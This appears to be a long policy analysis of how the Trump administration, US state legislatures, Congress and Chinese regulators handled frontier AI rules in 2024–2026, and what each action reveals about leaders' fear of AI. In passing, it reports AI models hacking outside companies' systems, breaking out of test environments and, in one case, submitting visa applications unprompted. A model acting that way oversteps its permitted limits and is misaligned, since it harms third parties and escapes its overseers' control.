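WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives the fullest account of why Trump signed. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal after the cancellation. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that their models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30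 days, and approved the order that night.

If this is right, Trump changed his mind because the companies had agreed to the terms. He may also have heard more about the danger, but WIRED doesn't mention any new intelligence or test result from those twelve days. Its sources seem to include people on the winning side, who had an interest in crediting the outcome to patient persuasion.

People in Washington disagreed about who had won. Politico called the shorter window the industry's latest victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that those who wanted to speed up AI were still in charge. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

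Cooksey's reading fits the text better. Sacks feared that a voluntary system would turn into a licensing system, and the text kept all the features that worried him. The government would still set the threshold for a covered model and help choose who saw it first. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 mainly made it less burdensome for companies. It also partly answered Trump's worry about China, because a shorter review would reduce the U.S. lead by less.

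WIRED reported that the order also allowed Treasury Secretary Bessent to begin exploring talks with China about a similar framework, which he had put off until the administration settled its policy at home. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to read the order as a sign that Bessent wanted to talk. It was a weaker sign that the president did, since he had nearly left Bessent with nothing to offer.

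### Whether a release needs approval

Officially, American developers don't need permission to release a model. The signed order kept the clause ruling out compulsory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required permits without a statute. In practice, the following weeks looked very different.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute in New York, called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying that officials had asked for this. The administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch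 on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Later in July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration didn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report.

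Officials completed the testing framework in early August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which in practice meant those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies might not have to take part. Executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the White House still hadn't published the framework.

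So the strongest closed models from those three companies seem to need government approval in practice, at least when officials object. No published rule requires a company to wait, but after June no large developer could assume that the government would allow a launch it opposed. Makers of American open models, which anyone can download, face no such review.

An analyst who read only the order would therefore underestimate how far Trump's administration was willing to interfere with AI companies. But the way it interfered doesn't suggest much fear of losing control of AI. Export controls on foreign users make sense if the worry is that rival armies and spies will get the models, but they do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

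The exemption for open models is odd even if the rule is meant as a defence against hackers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The best American open models may not yet be dangerous enough to worry about. If they are, the exemption looks like a favour to their makers or an attempt to compete with China's cheap open models.

Anthropic's treatment may have had other causes too. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but argues that the president's record of punishing opponents makes it hard to give him the benefit of the doubt.

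虎嗅网's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, described GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 as the first generation of models "licensed" by the White House. It listed five abilities as the main targets of American control, including biological and chemical knowledge and AI's ability to improve itself. But its evidence on self-improvement was what OpenAI and Anthropic had said about their own models, and the tests in Trump's order cover only hacking ability. Chinese readers could easily have attributed the companies' fears to the American government.

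### From "hoax" to auditors

By September the companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for a slowdown. Trump responded on 14 September with a post calling himself "the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that the hoax he meant was the idea that AI would destroy the world and "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared such fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy".

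Trump's officials were less dismissive. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described an administration split over whether to rein in AI and a president who wasn't worried about extinction. Four days after Trump's post, Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. Both articles are second-hand, but if they are right, at least some of the private alarm was about an economic crash.

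Fifteen days after the post, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Under the accord, the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and its text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law one day. The companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

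That same day Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, but he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" He also said that the executives had agreed to help pay for local schools or lower energy costs so that people would stop opposing data centres in their towns. *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the press session ended abruptly when a reporter began to challenge him about the "hoax" remark.

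Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks had fought even a voluntary review, so his approval suggests that the accord would place little burden on the industry.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology.

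Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from Trump's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". That week the task force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting problems. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

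Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for the promises in the accord. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary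 and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. ifeng reported that the "key areas" the controls should monitor had not yet been fully defined.

### Three readings of the same president

Each of these readings of Trump has some support in the record.

| Reading | Facts in its favour | Facts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump changed his mind | He went from "hoax" in September to a task force in October and audit deadlines in December | He opposed "robust regulation" on 19 November, and nothing since September is compulsory |
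| Trump follows the latest pressure | He cancelled the order after phone calls and signed it once companies accepted 30 days | Supporters who wanted compulsory tests got nothing |
| Trump worries about cyberattack but not loss of control | The order tests only hacking ability, and he ridicules fears of an AI takeover | He dropped a cybersecurity order at a few hours' notice |

If Trump changed his mind, he would have had to do so in the 15 days between the "hoax" post and the accord, and on the day of the accord he was still promising never to hold the technology back. The hacking incidents could have frightened him. The choice of the intelligence director to lead the task force gives this reading some support, as does the study of "model control", a subject that the June order left out. But the task force decided on that study. A president who had come to fear losing control of AI would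 probably have asked his officials for at least one compulsory measure by December, or stopped saying that companies should police the danger themselves.

Frazier and Rozenshtein expected policy to depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". That explains the timing of events in May and June well. It explains less about what Trump signed, because a president who simply gave in to his latest visitor should have alternated between strict and loose rules, and Trump's written position hardly changed. Everything he signed was voluntary, had the support of leading AI companies and did not interfere with the race with China.

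The last-visitor theory also doesn't easily explain why Sacks took part in the June meeting and still lost. A better version is that Trump will accept a safety measure once the leading companies do, and that officials such as Wiles and Bessent know this and seek the companies' agreement first.

Electoral pressure partly explains what the White House did in the autumn. The accord came five weeks before the congressional elections, at a meeting meant to calm public fears about AI, and Trump stressed how popular data centres would become. But if votes had been the only motive, the White House could have stopped pursuing the accord after November. Instead, a month after the polls closed, it got six companies to repeat their promises with dates attached, although this required little of the White House.

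The cyberattack explanation fits the June order best, but it describes Trump's officials better than Trump. Bessent led the response to Mythos, Hegseth wanted to keep such models from adversaries, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Trump's only well-documented personal decision in the spring was to cancel the order. He signed it after his officials found terms that the industry would accept. A president who was very worried about attacks on hospitals and banks might have complained about the 90 days, but he would have been less likely to cancel the whole order on the morning of the ceremony.

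The line between cyberattacks and loss of control has also become less clear since June. When an AI model breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to, that is both a cyberattack and a small loss of control. Officials who first worried about foreign hackers could come to worry about the models themselves, and the task force's interest in "model control" may be an early sign of that. Trump's mockery of marching robots doesn't rule out such a concern, because he was ridiculing its silliest form.

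### What a careful analyst could conclude

The June order should barely change a foreign government's estimate of Trump's beliefs. Suppose its analysts started, as in the earlier example, with a 30% chance that he was a concerned leader. Leading companies had accepted the order and it forced nobody to do anything, so perhaps 95% of concerned presidents and 80% of unconcerned ones would have signed it. With these numbers, which are also invented, the signature raises the estimate only to about 34%.

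The "hoax" post matters more. Most worried presidents would not call the danger a fraud while their own officials were trying to contain it, though they might play it down to calm investors. If an unconcerned president were three times as likely as a worried one to write that post, the estimate would fall from 34% to about 15%. Trump's softer remarks in November should raise it only slightly, since he attached the condition about China to one and took back much of the other.

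The evidence is better for the people around him. Bessent backed the order before and after the cancellation, wanted talks with China and now sits on the task force. Wiles used her own influence to help revive the order. Analysts could reasonably conclude that both take the dangers of advanced models seriously, though the concern they have shown is about attacks on American systems. A Treasury secretary has good reason to worry about banks whether or not he thinks AI could kill millions. Hegseth's worry about adversaries could even speed up the race, because it is a reason to stay ahead of them.

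The summer's restrictions show that this administration will delay a profitable American product, even without a clear legal basis, when officials think foreigners or hackers could misuse it. A Chinese analyst would be wrong to treat that as willingness to slow development, because Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training stronger models while they waited, and delaying public access doesn't erase a lead. Trump could also revoke the order by himself at any time.

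Trump has given America's lead over China as his reason for cancelling a rule, for wanting little to do with Beijing and for setting limits on guardrails. Because he kept returning to it while his tone on safety changed, it is the best guide to his priorities in the record. It doesn't show what he would do if the lead disappeared, since he has described caution as a disadvantage for a country that is ahead. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If the science advisers report by then that developers can't reliably control their strongest models, a compulsory limit on American companies while China was catching up would be the first strong evidence that Trump himself was afraid.

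## American legislatures: conviction, voters and campaign money

Trump could cancel an AI order and sign it twelve days later because nobody had to vote on it. The American statutes on catastrophic AI risk have all come from state legislatures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three that existed by October 2026, in California, New York and Illinois. The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

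State politicians' fears are only indirect evidence of what national leaders believe. But members of Congress have been copying these state laws, and Gavin Newsom, who vetoed one California AI bill and signed another, may run for president in 2028.

### One governor, two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

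Wiener had reasons to avoid the subject. AI companies are important employers in his city, and Nancy Pelosi, whom he hoped to succeed in Congress, opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source AI.

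Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend something better, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on their report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish documents on how they follow good safety practice and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its compulsory audits.

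The supporters had also changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta did not fight it the way they had fought SB 1047, although some trade groups still objected. By then Newsom was also presenting himself as Trump's main opponent. Signing an AI law fit that role, because the federal government was trying to stop states from passing such laws.

Newsom's veto and later signature reveal little about his beliefs, and they don't show that he became worried about AI between the two Septembers. In the earlier invented figures, 70% of concerned leaders and 98% of unconcerned ones refuse a rule when there is strong pressure against it. When there is strong pressure for a rule, 90% of concerned leaders and 70% of unconcerned ones adopt it. Using those figures, an analyst who began with a 30% chance that Newsom was concerned would lower it to 23% after the veto and raise it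 to 28% after the signature.

That result depends on how the analyst classifies the politics of SB 53. If Newsom faced little pressure either way, the figures for that case (60% and 10%) would raise the estimate to 65%. But those figures seem wrong for SB 53. The 10% implies that nine in ten unconcerned leaders would reject the rule, yet SB 53 required companies to publish the sort of document that most of them already published. A governor who thought the danger was nonsense could have signed it with little regret.

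Newsom's written reasons are slightly better evidence of what he believes than either decision. When he vetoed SB 1047, he accepted Wiener's premise, although calling the fear of catastrophe overblown, as many of the bill's opponents did, would have pleased the industry more. But he also had a reason to sound sympathetic, because most of his own party had voted for the bill.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the academics who led Newsom's group, contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of SB 53 a year on. It argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Those choices could also reveal more about the state's leaders than the signing did, because fewer voters are watching. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives an example of the problems those leaders would face. Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could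 end humanity, yet his company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare and general safety document, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

### New York and the spread of one text

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman from Manhattan who had worked as an engineer at the data company Palantir, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in New York. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

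New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, held the bill for six months. Governors there can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards, and Hochul used this power to replace most of the text with language close to California's. Her changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores and his Senate partner kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and got a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

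Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. That defied the president, but defying him does most New York Democrats no political harm. She gave way on the clauses that the companies hated most.

The two governors' choices fit a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that legislators were returning with narrower bills after governors vetoed or blocked their earlier ones.

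Wiener and Bores fit the description of a legislative entrepreneur well, since each kept a proposal alive when dropping it would have been easier. Both also gave up the part that would have stopped a dangerous release. That concession makes the laws weaker evidence that the governors, who insisted on the cuts, feared catastrophe. It weakens the evidence less for the two sponsors, who probably had to choose between a weak law and none. Such proposals no longer depended on either man by May 2026, when Illinois legislators passed a similar bill with compulsory audits.

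Bullock notes that the transparency rules in the three state laws are substantially identical, and that a federal draft in June 2026 copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. A foreign analyst who counted these as four separate signs of American alarm would overstate the evidence, because they repeat much of the same text.

### A resignation and its audience

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon was a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Several researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

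Their proposals had little in common. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require every AI system to have a switch that lets humans turn it off. Moran called for prudence and said the country needed AI to flourish. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee, a temporary panel with members from both parties.

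The top Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported Gallego's committee because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to spend time learning about AI when another panel could do the work.

So a vote for the select committee would be almost no evidence that a member feared extinction. Some members disliked the idea because it might take business away from their own committees, so a vote against it would be little better as evidence of what a member believed. Even a member who fully believed Coxon's warning could oppose the panel to protect a chairmanship.

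House leaders reacted less. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader AI bill. The House had four working days left before the election. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won. On 16 September, two Democrats organised members of both parties to press House leaders to act, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

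Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, took a different position from the anonymous lawmaker. Five days after Coxon's post, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" from companies and workers in his state. If so, Coxon didn't persuade him of anything new. But he didn't introduce his strongest bill until December. Most likely, he was already concerned and Coxon made it worthwhile to act. Before accepting that, an analyst would want to see what Schiff said about extinction in 2024, because by September 2026 it was politically convenient to claim a long-standing concern.

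### Three bills in early December

By 4 December, members of Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before them, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

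| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who checks the models | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent private organisations |
| Release of a model | Allowed unless the government steps in | The model must meet government safety standards | Needs approval in advance |
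| Power to limit the pace of development | No specific power | Yes | No specific power |

Under the July version of FRONTIER, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a private organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for 45 days and later for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

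The July text also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, so it would have limited the executive as well as the companies. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which gave some legislators reason to want a fixed procedure whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

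MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would turn that summer's informal approvals into a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors had released an outline on 19 November. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, the only Republican, spoke of clear rules, outside checks and leaving room for Utah. Someone could support the bill for those reasons without believing that AI might kill millions.

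SAFE AI has the clause that would matter most to a rival government. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, could limit how fast companies' models gained abilities, or the resources that went into them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which in effect would let it forbid AI research without human involvement. A government set on winning the race would dislike that power far more than a duty to publish safety plans.

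The clause would still leave the decision to the executive. A Commerce Secretary who feared falling behind China could choose never to use it. Most of the bill would also take effect only after 18 months. If the bill passed, a foreign analyst would learn that Congress was willing to let the Secretary slow development, but would have to watch the Secretary to learn anything more.

### Why Trahan stopped overriding the states

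Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, changed her position on state AI laws twice in six months. Her reasons are easier to examine than those of most legislators because she published each version of her position.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. Bullock reports that Trahan agreed, writing that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and be checked twice a year by licensed auditors, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fines could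 have reached $1 million a day.

Trahan was under pressure before the draft appeared. That week Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that had criticised the use of SB 53 as a federal standard, began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opponents in industry, civil society and the unions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defended the draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), saying it would turn the best state rules into national standards.

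In July Trahan and Obernolte replaced the draft's safety sections with the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks taking comments and had narrowed the draft's override of state laws. Under the bill, states could not add their own duties on catastrophic risk in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but they could regulate how people used AI and protect children. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, then supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation remained opposed, partly because the narrower override no longer had an end date. By December the bill no longer overrode stronger state laws and Obernolte was no longer formally involved, though Trahan said they were still talking.

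Trahan kept the audits and incident reports in every version and strengthened the enforcement. Bullock had complained that nobody could tell from the June draft what would happen to a company whose precautions were inadequate, and the July bill gave the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend its models. If Trahan had cared only about the attacks on her, the easiest response would have been to abandon the project in June.

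Trahan gave up the clause her critics were attacking. This fits the advocacy coalition framework, in which a committed legislator gives ground on details but keeps the central duty. The override had probably been Obernolte's condition from the start, since Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI before it came up. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, she needed a Republican partner less and could drop the override.

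So pressure explains most of what happened to the override, and her conviction explains why there was still a bill. She named a model's hacking ability as her reason for acting, so her persistence is good evidence that she takes dangerous AI seriously but weaker evidence that she fears losing control of it. The dates don't show how much each kind of pressure contributed in the autumn, when Coxon's warning, the campaign groups and the election all pushed in the same direction.

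### What voters want, and how much

A poll can measure whether people like a rule without measuring whether they would change their vote over it. Only support strong enough to change votes puts much pressure on a leader.

Question wording makes voters' views on AI rules hard to measure, and Governor Newsom could have cited a poll whether he signed or vetoed SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill three times in July and August 2024, and support rose from 59% to 70%. Its question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour after warning respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying state bureaucrats.

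Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites the clearest figure from that year, a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area. Their main reasons were the environment and quality of life. A legislator could satisfy most of these people by moving a data centre to the next county, which would not make AI models any safer.

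Johnson's plans for September fit that reading. The House was about to vote on data centres and no other AI issue, in the same week that members were talking about extinction. Few senior congressional staff in the Punchbowl News survey had expected AI to be a main concern for voters in the midterms.

Opinion on slowing AI down may have changed since then. Hashim and colleagues report a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. They expect AI to be a large issue in the 2028 election, and both Trahan and Moran have written for Transformer on how their parties should answer voters' worries. But voters can like a candidate who promises a slowdown without giving anything up. Analysts would learn more by asking people to rank a slowdown against prices, jobs and immigration, or asking whether they would accept a smaller lead over China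 in exchange for a slower AI industry.

Because this pressure is weak, early support for a rule is better evidence of what a member believes. A member who worked on catastrophic risk in the spring of 2026 had little to gain from voters, while one who took it up after September might have been thinking of the next election. Similarly, if a slowdown becomes popular by 2028, a presidential candidate's promise to bring one about will be nearly useless as evidence of what the candidate believes.

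### Money on both sides

Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter election rules, counted more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. Most of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center thinks the industry is following the example of cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily to get friendly legislators elected.

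The AI industry's total political spending is a poor measure of the pressure against safety rules, because the donors disagreed. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single set of light national rules to replace state laws, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main early funders were Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up separate groups to help AI-friendly candidates. Anthropic wanted stricter rules, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

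By those figures, the side that wanted looser rules started the year with about six times as much money as the other side. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Bond and McDaniel (2026) attribute the spending to divisions within the industry over what the future should look like.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that Bores, who was running for Congress, would be its first target. He was a state legislator with only one AI law to his name, so the rich group probably chose him to get other legislators' attention. Bores kept pressing Hochul to sign the RAISE Act anyway. His persistence is better evidence of his conviction than the law itself, although a candidate in a Democratic primary can also benefit from being opposed by billionaires.

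For other members, an analyst has to look at each race, because supporting a strict bill would be brave for a member facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising but not for one backed by Anthropic's money. Not all the pressure came from companies. Brad Carson, a former congressman, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps to run Public First. The advertisements against Trahan were meant to make her protect state laws, so legislators could face hostile spending for being too lenient as well as too strict.

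### Why companies ask for rules

After Coxon's warning, the Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman told Solender that everyone wanted AI regulation, "including the industry". Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring" for it. If they are right, a rival should expect unconcerned leaders to sign AI laws more often, for the reasons George Stigler and Bruce Yandle gave. But if companies ask for rules because their own tests frighten them, they are also giving leaders information that could make those leaders more worried.

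The evidence for sincere alarm is strongest among employees. Coxon gave up his shares. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, though several of their employers were lobbying against it. In a July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees, including some chief executives and chief scientists, asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, presented a bill on monitoring self-improving AI as a response to that statement.

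Employees' fears are not company policy, and executives might ask for regulation partly to stop worried researchers from leaving. Among the companies, Anthropic has the most consistent record. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei opposed a ten-year override of state AI laws as "too blunt" and wanted to require developers to disclose their testing methods, while other companies welcomed the override. OpenAI's position is harder to determine. In December 2026 Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", after Brockman had helped fund the campaign against the state laws that contained such standards.

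Commercial advantage explains some details of what companies want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one developer's plan for federal rules. Under the plan, CAISI would have to test each model before release, but it couldn't block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A company could then cite a government test without the risk that failing it would delay a product. A federal law that replaced those of California, New York and Illinois would also spare large developers from following several sets of rules.

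The idea that large companies want rules to keep out small ones fits the current bills less well. Under the July version of FRONTIER, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need continuous outside assessment, so start-ups would be exempt from it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had complained of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". It would have had less reason to complain if audits protected its members. MONITOR's licences might be a bigger obstacle for newcomers.

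A third account is that the companies want relief from a competition they can't afford. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to slow down more because they are spending money so fast than because of safety. Amodei's September essay suggested allowing the biggest companies to coordinate on a slower pace. Wimbish and Dayen call that a cartel, and they point to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up an organisation to regulate themselves.

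Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to train smaller models would save billions whether or not the models were dangerous. But they also report Altman saying that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". That doesn't easily fit their suspicion, because a company running out of money would normally want to sell shares sooner, although the alarm over AI might also have lowered the price it could get.

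A company might ask for a slowdown that binds everyone because it is sincerely alarmed or because it wants relief from competition, so the request alone doesn't show which, but the terms it supports might. SAFE AI includes a clause putting government evaluators in a company's offices, which saves the company no money and may expose things it would rather hide. Another clause makes the company liable for what its models do to outsiders, which could be very expensive. Lobbying to keep those clauses would be hard to explain by financial interest, while a company that supported only the limits on growth would look more like the ones Wimbish and Dayen describe.

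## China: rules made without competitive elections

China's top leaders write very little of the country's AI regulation, and the people who do write it face plenty of pressure from each other, from companies and sometimes from the public. So although Xi Jinping doesn't have to win competitive elections, a Chinese AI rule doesn't necessarily reflect leaders' beliefs more plainly than one from Washington or Sacramento.

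### Who writes the text

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced each clause of finished Chinese AI rules back to its origin. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events in the economy and society create demand for a rule. Xi's worldview and party ideology shape how officials understand the problem. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists then argue over solutions, and ministries and party bodies turn some of their ideas into a text. In practice, a proposal may move back and forth between these layers for years.

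*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) concludes that Xi and other top leaders sometimes give general guidance but have not been the key players in shaping AI rules. Xi sets a direction and settles disagreements that officials can't resolve themselves. Mid-level bureaucrats, academics, engineers and policy researchers at the big technology companies do most of the remaining work on the rules.

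The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, responded to several different pressures. It began with the party's anger in 2017 at Toutiao, a news app that let software rather than editors pick the headlines. In 2020 a magazine article about food couriers, based on research by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery algorithms put them in danger. Readers were furious, and within a year the draft included protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Officials added clauses on price discrimination during a wider crackdown on technology companies.

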